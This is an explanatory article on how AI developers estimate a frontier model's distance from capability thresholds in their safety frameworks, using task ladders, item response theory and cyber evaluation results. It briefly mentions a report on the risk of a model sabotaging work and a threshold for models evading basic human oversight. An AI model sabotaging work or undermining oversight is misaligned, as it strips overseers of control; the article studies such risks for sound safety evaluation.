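# Estimating how far a frontier AI model is from a capability threshold written in prose

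## What a distance to a capability threshold is, and who needs one

A frontier safety framework is a document in which an AI developer states in advance which abilities would make a model seriously dangerous, how its staff will test for them, and which protections it will add once a model has them. "Frontier" refers to the most capable models of the day. A capability threshold is the level of dangerous ability at which the developer commits to stronger protections. The distance to a threshold is an estimate of how much a model would have to improve to reach it. Developers write most of their thresholds in prose, but their tests produce scores, so someone has to judge how far from the threshold a model with a given score is.

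METR, a non-profit that works on AI safety, introduced the idea in 2023, and the AI company Anthropic published the first framework that September. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to write one. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) reports that twelve had done so by December 2025 and that nine of them used capability thresholds.

### Three frameworks and the names of their levels

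OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is the clearest example of the mechanism. OpenAI tracks three kinds of ability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Each has two thresholds, High and Critical. If a model reaches High, OpenAI must have adequate safeguards working before it releases the model. If a model reaches Critical, OpenAI must have adequate safeguards working while the model is still in development. If it has not yet worked out what those safeguards would be, its rule is to halt further development. An internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, and the company's leadership decides. The current version of the framework, version 2, dates from April 2025. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), a statement from August, OpenAI promised to revise it.

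Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (version 3.1, 2026), which also applies to Google DeepMind, sets thresholds called Critical Capability Levels. They cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattack, harmful manipulation and automated machine-learning research. In April 2026 Google added a lower tier, Tracked Capability Levels, for risks it considers significant but less than severe.

Anthropic's framework has changed the most. Until February 2026 the company sorted its safeguards into numbered AI Safety Levels, and a model that crossed a threshold needed the next level. The "CBRN-3" threshold, for instance, covered helping people with basic technical training to make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and a model that reached it needed the third level of safeguards. In the original version, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic also committed to pause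 if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level.

The company then rewrote its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (Anthropic, 2026), and on 2 December it still listed version 3.4 as current (Anthropic, 2026). The thresholds have descriptive names, such as "Non-novel chemical/biological weapons production" and "Automated R&D in key domains". For each one, Anthropic lists what it plans to do itself and, separately, what it thinks the whole industry should do. It says it cannot commit to following the industry recommendations unilaterally. Crossing a threshold therefore has fewer automatic consequences than it used to, but the company still has to determine where its models stand relative to it.

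### Capability, risk and computing power

A developer could base a threshold on something other than capability. The Frontier Model Forum's *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), a brief from an industry body, compares the main options. A compute threshold is a set amount of computation used in training. Anyone with the training records can check it, but it is a poor guide to danger because better algorithms let developers build capable models with less computation. The Forum recommends it only as a first filter.

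A risk threshold is a limit on expected harm, stated as a probability and a size of damage. Aviation regulators set one when they cap the chance of catastrophic failure per flight hour. They rely on accident records and well-understood failure modes, which AI developers lack. A capability threshold is more closely tied to harm than a quantity of computation is, and it is easier to measure than a probability of catastrophe. But it doesn't account for who gets access to an ability and what defences they meet, which affect how much harm the ability does.

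Developers connect a capability to a harm through a threat model, which describes who could cause the harm, the steps they would take and the obstacles a model might remove. Google's staff first identify the main foreseeable paths to severe harm, then define each Critical Capability Level as the minimal set of abilities a model would need to help someone follow one of those paths.

Many threat models depend on uplift, which is how much more a person can achieve with the AI model than with a stated alternative, such as internet search alone. A model may give detailed information about a weapon and still provide little uplift if the same information is in any library or if the main obstacle is laboratory skill.

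Testers cannot measure most of this directly. They cannot, for example, ask volunteers to attack a real hospital's computers. Instead they use proxy tasks, which are safe, measurable tasks that stand in for the dangerous ones, such as breaking into a practice network or exploiting a software flaw that its maker has already repaired. A model can do well on the proxy and fail at the real task, or the reverse, and how much its performance on the two differs is a matter of judgement.

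### Four ways to state a distance

To illustrate the units, suppose a developer sets its threshold at a model that "significantly helps untrained people carry out a serious cyberattack". The threat model is a person with no background in programming or security who wants to disable a regional hospital's network but currently lacks the skill. The developer has promised stronger safeguards before it releases any model that reaches the threshold, and it needs twelve months to build and test them.

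Its newest model is M2, the successor to M1. The security team has sorted proxy tasks into a task ladder of six levels, from textbook exercises at level 1 to long intrusions into a well-defended practice network at level 6. M1 reliably completes tasks up to level 2, and M2 up to level 3. The team provisionally guesses that significant help for untrained people begins at level 5, so that level is the anchor, the point on the ladder that represents the threshold. No trial with real people has tested this guess yet.

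The team can now state M2's distance in four ways.

- In steps of task difficulty, M2 is at level 3 and the anchor at level 5, so the distance is two levels.
- In effective compute, which is training computation adjusted for better algorithms, the distance is a multiple. M2 took four times the effective compute of M1 and climbed one level. If each of the next two levels costs the same factor, the line is 4 × 4 = 16 times away.
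- In months, the answer depends on how fast effective compute grows. Anthropic illustrates its own policy with a year in which developers use three times the computation and make algorithms three times as efficient, which multiplies to 9. At that pace a factor of 16 takes log 16 / log 9 ≈ 1.26 years, or about 15 months.
- As a probability that M2 has already crossed the line, the team's estimate is 10%.

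Whether M2 is near the threshold depends on which of these measures a manager reads. A factor of 16 sounds remote, but fifteen months leaves only three to spare, because the safeguards take twelve. The time left can also shrink without any change in M2 or its place on the ladder. One of the conditions in Anthropic's threshold for automated research is a doubling of the rate of progress, which in its illustration means growth of 81 times in a year instead of 9. At that rate the same factor of 16 takes under eight months, and the developer is already more than four months late in starting on its safeguards.

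Each conversion between units also adds an assumption that could be wrong. Here, the conversion from levels to effective compute is based on a single pair of models. OpenAI observed in its 2025 framework that advances in reasoning can unlock new capabilities without as much training as before. Such an advance could raise a model two levels with the training expected for one.

Unlike the other measures, the probability describes the team's uncertainty rather than a length. There can still be a 10% chance that a model's safeguards are overdue when the model is two levels below the best guess for the threshold. The anchor might belong at level 3, or the testers may have got less out of M2 than a determined attacker would. Better capability elicitation (more effort on prompts, tools and computing time) would reveal any such shortfall. The 10% can rise without any change in the model, for example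 after a trial in which untrained people do better with M2 than expected.

### What the estimate is for

The developer's own staff are the first to need a distance, because they have to decide how often to test. A full round of dangerous-capability tests is slow and expensive, and staff can wait longer before retesting a model that is far from every threshold. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), the version before the rewrite, required a comprehensive assessment once a model was notably more capable than the last one to undergo such an assessment. That meant either a gain equivalent to four times the effective compute, or six months of accumulated improvements in fine-tuning and other ways of drawing out a model's abilities.

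At growth of 9 times a year, a fourfold increase takes between seven and eight months, so the six-month limit comes first. At 81 times a year, it takes less than four months, so the compute trigger comes first. Testing more often can also make the results worse. Anthropic had earlier lengthened its interval from three months to six because rushed testing lowered their quality. Google ties its schedule to distance more openly. It may test more often if the rate of progress suggests that its safety buffer, the gap between a warning level and the threshold itself, is no longer adequate.

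A second use is deciding when to start building safeguards, which take time to design and more time to attack and repair. Anthropic's 2025 version included a milestone for this purpose, which a model would reach when it could do a wide range of software tasks that take a person two to eight hours. The milestone was well below the company's thresholds for automated AI research, and the company aimed to have its next security standard in place, or nearly so, by the time a model reached it. The Frontier Model Forum points out that thresholds set in advance also let deployers and regulators prepare before a hazard appears. Some governments now legally require parts of these frameworks.

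The hardest use of a distance estimate is deciding when to act before there is proof. Under its 2025 rule, Anthropic would treat a model as having crossed a threshold unless it could show that the model was sufficiently below it. On 7 August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out the Critical level for cybersecurity in a model called Astra. OpenAI tightened security and paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet the new standard. After more testing, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) concluded on 1 September that the model met the threshold. Waiting for that conclusion would have meant more than three weeks of work on a Critical-level model under the older controls. If the later tests had indicated that Astra was below the threshold, acting early would have delayed some research.

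### Distance without a figure

The frameworks already rely on the idea of distance. Under the 2025 version of its framework, Anthropic could release a model with its existing safeguards if the model's capabilities were "sufficiently far away from the existing Capability Thresholds". Google can move a warning level that a model has reached if the risks remain acceptable and "model capabilities remain distant from a CCL", meaning a Critical Capability Level. Neither company attaches a number to "far" or "distant". The fourfold and six-month triggers are numbers, but they measure how far a model has come since its last full test, not how far it is from a threshold.

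Anthropic's first policy did include a figure of this kind, a sixfold buffer in scale. In October 2024, reviewing the first year, Anthropic (2026) reported in the policy's version history that its tests in one domain had not been designed to establish that buffer, and that its techniques "aren't capable of giving confident buffer predictions". It had relied on observation and rough prediction instead. Anthropic thought this posed minimal risk while capabilities improved fairly smoothly with scale, but said it might need quantitative predictions later.

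In February 2026, Anthropic determined that its model Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross the threshold then called AI R&D-4, the ability to do the whole job of an entry-level researcher at the company. It also wrote that ruling this out with confidence was becoming increasingly difficult and required more subjective assessment than it would like. It published a separate report on the risk that the model might sabotage work, rather than rely on that judgement alone. In its current policy, Anthropic says it cannot yet specify in much detail which evaluations will determine whether a model has passed a threshold.

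## What a threshold written in prose leaves undecided

Better tests would remove only part of this difficulty. A test result helps evaluators place the model, but a distance has two ends, and the far end is a phrase such as "significantly helps untrained people". Before evaluators can place that end too, the developer has to settle five things:

- the actor: who uses the model, and what they already know and own
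- the baseline: what the same people could achieve without the model
- the task: what they are trying to do
- the size of the improvement that counts
- the severity of the harm that would follow

A different answer to any of these questions can change the estimated distance, even for the same model. For Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025), outside testers examined how much the model could help with chemical and biological weapons. They found that it might save time for technically trained users, while less trained users got minimal and sometimes negative value. Gemini 3 Pro was therefore closer to a threshold for helping trained chemists than to one for helping novices.

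### Three thresholds in five parts

The table applies the list to three real thresholds, one of them for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) threats.

| | OpenAI: Critical level, cybersecurity | Google: CBRN uplift level 1 | Anthropic: non-novel chemical/biological weapons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actor | The model itself, with tools but no human help, or with only a high-level goal | "Low to medium resourced actors" | People with "basic technical backgrounds", such as a science degree |
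| Baseline | None in the definition; a general rule mentions the tools of 2021 | The same actors without generative AI | None given |
| Task | Finding unknown software flaws and building working attacks on them, or planning and executing a novel attack | "Reference scenarios" | Making or obtaining a weapon, and deploying it |
| Improvement | Success against "many hardened" systems, or against "hardened targets" | "Uplift" that adds expected harm | "Significantly help" |
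| Severity | Thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage | "Severe scale" | "Serious potential for catastrophic damages" |

OpenAI's definition is the most concrete about the task, but it still depends on the words "many" and "hardened". A system is hardened when its makers have added defences and closed off easy ways in, which is a matter of degree. "Many" could mean five products or five hundred. The company's lower level, High, refers to "reasonably hardened targets", so part of the distance from High to Critical depends on what "reasonably" means. When OpenAI judged that Astra had reached Critical, the expert-led tests it described were against a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. Someone who takes "many" to mean dozens of separately tested systems would want more evidence.

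Google defines its actor by resources, so a trained chemist with little money and a wealthy amateur could both qualify, though they need very different help. The task is just as hard to determine from outside, because Google DeepMind's *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (2025) omits the details of the company's threat models to prevent misuse. That is a good reason, but without those details nobody outside the company can check how far a model is from completing a scenario.

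Anthropic used to specify more in its wording than it does now. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025) reproduces the May 2025 version, which compared attackers who had full access to the model with attackers who had the online resources of 2023. The attackers had funding and up to a year, but no specialised expertise at the start. The current threshold for non-novel weapons omits both the one-year limit and the baseline. For novel weapons, Anthropic does describe the actor, a team with, for example, millions of dollars and recent PhDs from top programmes, and the baseline, a world with no AI models better than the best of 2023. The model has to replace a kind of specialist of whom there are perhaps hundreds in the world, and the weapon has to be capable of harm on the scale of COVID-19 or worse.

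The size of the uplift is the hardest part of a threshold to define. All the biosafety thresholds that the Frontier Model Forum reviewed describe the uplift as "significant", "meaningful" or "material", and each developer has to judge how much uplift that means. Two companies could test the same model, agree on every result and still disagree about whether it has crossed the threshold.

### The zone where informed people disagree

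Words like these are vague, meaning that they have borderline cases. A model that cannot explain what a firewall does is clearly below the threshold, and one that let any teenager shut down a hospital in an afternoon would be clearly above it. Between them are models about which people who know all the facts still disagree, because the wording does not decide the case. "Tall" is vague in the same way. Two people can agree that a man is 181 centimetres tall and disagree about whether he is tall, and measuring him more accurately would not settle the disagreement.

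In the invented example, suppose three members of the security team read "significantly helps" differently. One thinks any measurable improvement is significant, and expects a model at level 4 of the task ladder to provide it. Another thinks people must succeed about three times as often with the model's help, which suggests level 5. The third thinks the model must help untrained people do as well as professionals, which suggests level 6.

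M2 is at level 3, so the threshold is one, two or three levels away, depending on how it is read. If each level takes four times the effective compute of the one before, reaching the threshold takes 4 to 64 times M2's effective compute. At growth of 9 times a year, that takes between seven and a half months and almost 23 months. If safeguards take twelve months, the developer should have started on them more than four months ago if the threshold is one level away, but can wait more than ten months if it is three levels away.

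More testing of M2 would make the team surer that it is at level 3, but would not narrow the range of levels where the threshold might be. Even a trial with real people would not settle where the threshold is on its own, because it could measure how much a model at level 4 helps them but not whether that much help is "significant".

### A definition that changed between two models

Google DeepMind's experience in 2025 shows how much can depend on a threshold's wording. On 1 August it published the model card for Gemini 2.5 Deep Think. At that time, a model reached the first CBRN uplift level if it could "significantly assist a low-resourced actor with dual-use scientific protocols" (laboratory procedures with both peaceful and harmful applications) and if that help substantially increased the actor's ability to cause a mass casualty event.

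Google DeepMind found that Deep Think gave uplift in some stages of some routes to harm. The model had enough technical knowledge to reach the alert threshold, a warning level below the capability threshold. Further study was needed to tell whether it had reached the capability threshold too, but the company added safeguards and released the model without waiting for the answer.

In September, Google DeepMind published a new version of its framework that redefined the level. A model now reaches the level if it gives low to medium resourced actors uplift "resulting in additional expected harm at severe scale". In its November report on Gemini 3 Pro, the company wrote that it could not at first rule out that Deep Think had reached the level, but that later analysis confirmed it had not. It also wrote that Gemini 3 Pro had not even reached the alert threshold under the new definition.

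Gemini 3 Pro did notably better than its predecessor, Deep Think, on a set of questions about molecular cloning, and about as well on a test of troubleshooting in virology laboratories. Yet it ended up further from the threshold than Deep Think had been in August.

The company's reason was that its older method had focused mainly on capability in isolation, whereas the new one "is more appropriately calibrated to real world harm". Measuring capability can give a very different impression of a model from measuring harm. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that an attack has four steps, and an unaided attacker has a 20% chance at the first and a 10% chance at each of the other three. The whole attack then succeeds 0.2 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.0002 of the time, or twice in 10,000 attempts. A model that doubles the chance at the first step raises this to four in 10,000. Doubling the attacker's chances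 sounds like a substantial gain in ability, but it adds two successes in every 10,000 attempts. To estimate the expected harm, the developer still has to estimate how many people would try and how much damage each success would do.

Google DeepMind's findings on Gemini 3 Pro fit this distinction. The model's answers were mostly accurate but added little to what was already on the web and lacked the detail that attackers with few resources would need. Most of the uplift was time saved, which the company judged too little to increase expected harm at a severe scale.

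The rewrite widened the actor from "low-resourced" to "low to medium resourced", which by itself would make the threshold easier to reach. It also dropped the words "significantly" and "substantial". The move from ability to expected harm made the threshold harder to reach and, judging by the November verdict, had the larger effect.

The objection is that the company changed the definition just after a model had come close to it. An outsider cannot tell how much of Gemini 3 Pro's greater distance from the threshold comes from the model and how much from the new wording. Gekker, Segal and colleagues (2025) give a general reason for this objection in *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?*, though they do not discuss this case. They argue that experts should agree on a threshold while they design the evaluation, because disputes during the final assessment do far more damage. They also prefer capability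 thresholds to risk thresholds. Google DeepMind concedes that its estimates of harm are "highly uncertain given the lack of historical and empirical data".

Neither point shows that the new definition is worse. A developer that finds a flaw in its threshold ought to fix it, and the company kept its CBRN safeguards on Gemini 3 Pro as a precaution. But it judged Gemini 3 Pro only under the new definition. Judging both models under both definitions would have separated the effect of changing the definition from the effect of changing the model.

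### Significant harm and severe harm

Google's Tracked Capability Levels create a similar problem with severity. The CBRN version covers the same actors and kind of scenarios as uplift level 1, but applies to attacks that could cause what Google calls "significant but not severe harm". *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a 2026 commentary by a member of GovAI's team, welcomes the earlier warning but objects that Google's framework never explains how to tell significant from severe harm in practice.

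Without that explanation, a model at the lower level could be any distance from the upper one, or could already have reached it. A figure would help settle some cases. For example, OpenAI's definition of severe harm starts at thousands of people dead or gravely injured, so evaluators can at least agree that an attack with fifty victims falls short of it.

Google's other tracked level concerns stealth and situational awareness, meaning a model's ability to get around basic oversight and discover facts about its own deployment. A model reaches it when, without further safeguards, "we cannot rule out the model significantly undermining human control". The threshold therefore depends partly on what evaluators know. An unchanged model could drop out of the level after a better test, or return to it if evaluators came to doubt an old one. The GovAI commentary calls the definition notably vague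 and the level arguably the most important to get right.

### Comparing a model with other AI models

The baseline can also change. Amazon's threshold refers to uplift beyond "other publicly available research or tools", so its baseline can rise whenever someone releases a better public model. The Frontier Model Forum calls this a "shifting goalpost", where a new model may add little to what people already have while its absolute capabilities become dangerous. OpenAI's baseline for help with biological weapons is fixed, because it uses the tools of 2021.

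A fixed year has drawbacks too. The Forum warns that it may prove too inflexible as the wider risk changes, and treats the choice of baseline as an open question. A past year is also hard to recreate in a test, because although testers can forbid volunteers to use a chatbot, they cannot easily give them the internet as it was in 2021.

Comparing each model only with the one before it is the riskiest choice. Suppose every release is 10% more effective than the last, and evaluators dismiss each gain as insignificant. After eight such gains, the newest model is 1.1⁸ ≈ 2.14 times as effective as the first. When Google DeepMind tested Gemini 3 Pro for harmful manipulation, the model did better than a baseline without generative AI but showed "no significant uplift versus prior models". Google's framework defines its misuse thresholds relative to the baseline without generative AI, so showing that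 a model is no better than its predecessor doesn't establish whether it is below the threshold.

Other companies' models can also affect what a developer does once a model has reached a threshold. When Google decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable, it may consider whether rival public models are equally capable and poorly protected. OpenAI may reduce its safeguards if another developer releases a High or Critical system without comparable ones. It must first confirm the release and judge that reducing safeguards would not meaningfully raise the overall risk, and it must also announce the change and stay more protective than the other developer. These rules change how the developer responds to a model that reaches the threshold, but they don't move the threshold. This is better for measuring distance than a threshold that moves, because a competitor's release cannot make a model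 appear further from it.

### Attempts to settle the meaning before testing

OpenAI runs automated tests on every model the framework covers. For each test, it sets an "indicative threshold" in advance, a score that would suggest the model may have reached a capability threshold. If the model stays below those scores, the Safety Advisory Group can conclude that it has not reached the capability threshold. If the group needs more evidence, it can order a "deep dive", such as attacks by human experts or laboratory studies.

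Choosing the score before the results are in stops anyone from changing it afterwards, but it does not settle what "many hardened" systems means. Whoever chooses the score has to rely on their own reading of the phrase, and the final decision is still a judgement on all the evidence.

Gekker and colleagues ask that a threshold be reasonably easy to measure, closely tied to the threat model, and clear enough that experts who see the results will agree on whether the model has exceeded it. Their example is software developers who work at power stations and other critical infrastructure and might attack from the inside. These developers can already program and know the site, so help with either is not critical. They lack the skill to move from machine to machine inside the network unnoticed. One possible threshold is therefore an AI system's ability to write malicious code and move through the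 network with a high probability of evading standard security products. "High probability" and "standard" are still undefined, but a percentage and a list of products would define them before testing began.

Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) argue in *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* that thresholds should be quantitative so that developers know when they are approaching them. Of the company policies they compare, the one from the AI developer Magic comes closest to this. One of its conditions is that the model cuts a malicious expert's cost of finding unknown flaws, or of breaking critical infrastructure, by a factor of at least ten. Another specifies an attacker with the skills of a talented computer science undergraduate, three months and $1 million of computing, but requires only that this person have a "substantial chance" of success.

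Jackson and colleagues disagree with Gekker's group about what the number should measure. Jackson's group thinks capability tests alone are too weakly connected to real attacks, and wants developers to combine them with other evidence in a model of the probability of harm. That probability is closer to Google DeepMind's expected harm, and calculating it again requires the same uncertain estimates.

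Thresholds for automated AI research are well suited to numbers because a developer can state them as a rate, such as a tripling of the pace of AI software progress. OpenAI's Critical level for self-improvement includes such a speed-up, defined as a generation's worth of improvement in one fifth of the time equivalent progress took in 2024, sustained for several months. Google refers to "AI progress substantially accelerating from historical rates" but gives no number.

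A threshold that includes a number can still be vague, as Anthropic found with its own rate threshold. The February 2026 version described AI that would compress two years of progress into one. Readers pointed out that this could mean doubling the rate of progress in AI capabilities or doubling researchers' productivity, and Anthropic clarified in April that it meant the rate of progress. The difference affects estimates of distance because doubling productivity does not necessarily double progress, so a model could meet the threshold much earlier under the productivity reading.

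In July, Anthropic also decided that steady progress would not count if it held only because help from AI was making up for a slowdown from other causes. It wrote that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". Rewording a threshold based on rates also can't change the fact that developers can observe a sustained acceleration only after it has begun. OpenAI labels its own speed-up condition a lagging indicator for that reason. It gives no number for its leading indicator, "a superhuman research-scientist agent".

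### Fixing the meaning in the invented example

The team responsible for M2 now rewrites its threshold. A model reaches the new threshold if untrained people using the model succeed in a reference exercise at least three times as often as untrained people with only internet access. The five parts are as follows.

- Actor: adults with no background in programming or security.
- Baseline: internet access without any AI model, including M1.
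- Task: an attack on a practice copy of a regional hospital's network, within five days.
- Improvement: a success rate at least three times the baseline.
- Severity: a success counts only if the hospital's records stay unavailable for a full day.

If 5% of the internet-only group succeed, the line is at 15%. If the team had let that group use M1 and M1 had raised their success rate to 10%, the line would have moved to 30%, and M2 would have looked safer even though its capabilities were the same.

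The ratio also limits which exercises will work, because the internet-only group's success rate can't be too high or too low. If more than a third of that group succeed, no model can triple the rate. If only one person in a thousand does, a model reaches the threshold by helping two more people per thousand succeed, a difference that no affordable trial could detect.

The choice of three is still a judgement, and the colleague who thinks any measurable improvement is significant can argue for a lower figure, but should do so before testing starts. Once the team has agreed on three, level 5 remains its best guess for the anchor, but the team can now check that guess with a trial that measures how people perform with a model at that level.

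## Placing a model on a ladder of increasingly hard tasks

Once a developer has decided what its threshold means, evaluators can measure how capable the model is now. They usually use a task ladder, giving the model harder and harder proxy tasks and noting the level at which it stops succeeding.

### Building the ladder

The tasks should come from the threat model, because a model's failure at a task is reassuring only if a real attacker would need to do something similar. Google DeepMind built its cybersecurity tests this way. It studied at least ten of the most damaging cyberattacks of the previous fifteen years, including ransomware and state espionage, and divided each into seven phases. Specialists estimated the cost of each phase. The company then identified four skills that such attacks require: reconnaissance, developing tools, using tools, and operational security, which means staying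 hidden during and after the attack. It wrote 50 challenges with an outside firm to test these skills. In each, the model must break into a prepared system and retrieve a hidden piece of text, the "flag", so success is easy to check.

Evaluators then grade the difficulty of the tasks. The quickest way is to ask experts to label each one. The Future of Life Institute's *Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) lists the labels for three earlier sets of cyber tasks: undergraduate level for the easy set, graduate level for the medium one and professional level for the hard one. However, experts can disagree about the labels, and a task that is hard for people is not always hard for a model.

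Timing people gives a finer scale. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt its tasks and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. It typically had about four attempts per task, but it had no valid measurement for 29% of the tasks and used an expert's estimate instead, as Nguyen and Fithian note in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026).

Evaluators can also count how many people complete each task. METR's times leave out failed attempts, so if one person in four finishes a task in two hours and the others give up, the task gets the same grade as one that everyone finishes in two hours. ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed the data in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* and found that accounting for these failures raises METR's estimates of what models can do by 28 to 47%.

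Finally, the evaluators run the model on every task several times, because it may succeed once and fail the next time. They then plot its success rate at each difficulty level. Irregular, a company that tests models for dangerous cyber abilities, describes the usual result in *Deriving Capability Levels From Evaluation Results*. The model succeeds nearly every time at the easy levels, less often through a middle zone, and almost never beyond some level. To get a single number, Irregular suggests choosing a success rate in advance, such as 10%, and finding the difficulty at which the curve crosses it.

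### The formula for the curve

Item response theory is a set of statistical methods for estimating people's ability and the difficulty of test questions from the same answers. Nguyen and Fithian apply it to AI models. In its simplest form, the Rasch model, the formula is

log(p / (1 − p)) = α − βθ

- p is the probability that the model succeeds at the task in one attempt. The fraction p / (1 − p) is the odds of success, so an 80% chance means odds of 4 to 1. The logarithm is the natural one.
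- α is the model's ability. A higher α improves the odds on every task.
- θ is the difficulty of the task.
- β is a positive number for how steeply success falls as tasks get harder. In the Rasch model it is the same for every AI model.

When the difficulty θ equals α / β, the right-hand side is zero, so the odds are even and the model succeeds 50% of the time.

Evaluators who have results from many models can use them to estimate a task's difficulty, θ, instead of relying on an expert's label. A task that both strong and weak models fail gets a high θ, even if its author thought it was easy.

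### Where M2 stands

In the invented example, the security team runs M2 on 20 tasks at each of the first five levels, ten times per task, or 200 runs per level.

| Level | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Successful runs | 96% | 80% | 45% | 12% | 1% |

M2's success rate drops from 80% at level 2 to 45% at level 3, so it is less reliable at level 3 than the team first thought. A straight line between those two points crosses 50% at 2 + (80 − 50) / (80 − 45) ≈ 2.86. If the team uses a 10% criterion instead, the crossing is between levels 4 and 5, at 4 + (12 − 10) / (12 − 1) ≈ 4.18.

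Fitting the logistic formula to all five points gives α ≈ 5.0 and β ≈ 1.76, which puts M2 at level 2.84 on the 50% criterion and 4.09 on the 10% criterion. How the curve is drawn makes little difference here, but using the 10% criterion instead of the 50% criterion places M2 more than a level higher.

The figure of 2.86 is less precise than it would be with 200 independent runs per level, because repeated runs of one task tend to end the same way. In METR's data, Nguyen and Fithian found that 83% of the sets of repeated runs were all successes or all failures, compared with about 60% expected from independent runs. If every run of a task ended the same way, the team would effectively have only 20 results at level 3, and the standard error there would be 11 percentage points instead of 3.5. One standard error in either direction would put M2 between 2.65 and 3.14. Repeating the same tasks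 would hardly narrow that range, so the team would need to add new ones.

### Attackers who can try again

A 12% success rate may be enough for an attacker who can try more than once. If M2's attempts at a level 4 task were independent, the probability of at least one success in ten attempts would be 1 − 0.88¹⁰ ≈ 72%. The 10% criterion therefore better reflects what M2 can do for someone who can retry freely. Lewis (2026) similarly argues in *General capability* that any success rate above zero at making scientific breakthroughs would be transformative.

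The calculation assumes that repeated attempts at a task are independent, and it becomes less accurate the more they fail together. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that, on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, OpenAI's GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third and had mixed results on the rest. Retrying would help only with the mixed third, so even a patient attacker might complete only about two-thirds of the tasks. Evaluators can avoid assuming independence by counting how many tasks the model solves at least once in ten runs.

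Whether an attacker can retry depends on the attack. Someone searching for flaws in their own copy of a program can fail a thousand times without anybody noticing, and can usually tell when an attempt has worked. Failed intrusions into a live network may alert its defenders, and a failed laboratory procedure can waste weeks of work and scarce materials. A low criterion such as 10% suits the search for flaws, while 50% or more suits the other two.

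Real evaluators use very different criteria. The AI Security Institute (AISI) in this table is a British government body that tests frontier models.

| Ladder | Attempts per task | What counts |
|---|---|---|
| METR, software tasks | 6 | Difficulty at which the fitted curve crosses 50% or 80% |
| AI Security Institute, narrow cyber tasks | 5, each with a limit of 2.5 million tokens (the units of text a model processes) | Average success rate |
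| Google DeepMind, cyber skills | 10 to 200 | At least one success |
| Irregular, general method | Several | Difficulty at which the curve crosses a preset rate, such as 10% |

Google DeepMind's rule comes closest to representing an attacker who can retry, but its results depend on the number of attempts. If a model has a 1% chance of solving a challenge on each independent attempt, it has about a 10% chance of solving it within ten attempts and an 87% chance within 200.

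The team responsible for M2 uses the 50% criterion, because repeated failures would alert the hospital's defenders, and places the model at 2.86. The anchor, the team's provisional guess at the level that matches the threshold, is level 5, so M2 is 2.14 levels short. The team chose that anchor by imagining a model that completes level 5 tasks about half the time. Subtracting the 10% figure from the same anchor would give a distance of 0.82 levels, but it would compare a position based on 10% success with an anchor based on 50% success. A team that prefers the 10% criterion has to choose its anchor again on that basis.

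### Measuring difficulty in human time

METR's ladder measures difficulty by how long a task takes a skilled person, rather than by numbered levels. METR introduced the resulting measure, the time horizon, in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). A model's 50% time horizon is how long a skilled person takes on tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. To estimate it, METR replaces θ in the formula with the logarithm of the human time and finds where the fitted curve crosses 50%. The 80% horizon is where the curve crosses 80%, so it is always shorter.

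GPT-4 had a horizon of about four minutes and GPT-5 one of about two hours and 17 minutes. These horizons measure how long the tasks take people, and the models usually finish much faster. The people whom METR times are new to the task, so a two-hour task is closer to two hours of work for a new freelancer than for an employee who knows the code.

A horizon in hours is easier to picture than a position on an arbitrary scale, and it lets METR track growth over many years. But METR's tasks mostly involve software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and METR expects horizons in other kinds of work to differ by orders of magnitude. An eight-hour horizon on these tasks is therefore weak evidence of how much a model could help someone with a biological weapon.

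### Two ladders for cyberattack

AISI grades its cyber tasks by the experience a person would need, from apprentice to expert. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* reports that the best models' success rate on apprentice-level tasks rose from under 9% in 2023 to around 50% in 2025, and that a model first completed an expert-level task in 2025. By April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was succeeding at expert-level tasks 73% of the time, according to AppSec Adventures' summary of *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* (2026).

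For the rungs above these separate tasks, AISI uses cyber ranges, which are practice networks that a model has to take over in a long series of steps. One of them, The Last Ones, has 32 steps and would take a person an estimated 20 hours. Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, in three of ten attempts, so it passes this rung if the required success rate is 10% but not if it is 50%. Counting completed steps gives a finer comparison, with Mythos Preview averaging 22 and the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaging 16.

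The Last Ones represents a small, weakly defended company. The AI Security Institute (AISI) then built harder ranges, and the hardest so far, Zero Energy, has stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. On 1 December, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that both OpenAI models had solved it in every completed run. An earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had never solved it. According to Geo News' *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra needed just over five hours, and the speed of progress surprised the institute.

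Google DeepMind's 50 cyber challenges include 12 that it grades as hard, meaning the level of an experienced professional. Its Gemini 2.5 models solved six of the 12, and Gemini 3 Pro solved 11. The company had expected these challenges to become too easy, so it had already prepared a second version. Gemini 3 Pro solved none of the 13 challenges in that version, each of which simulates an attack from start to finish.

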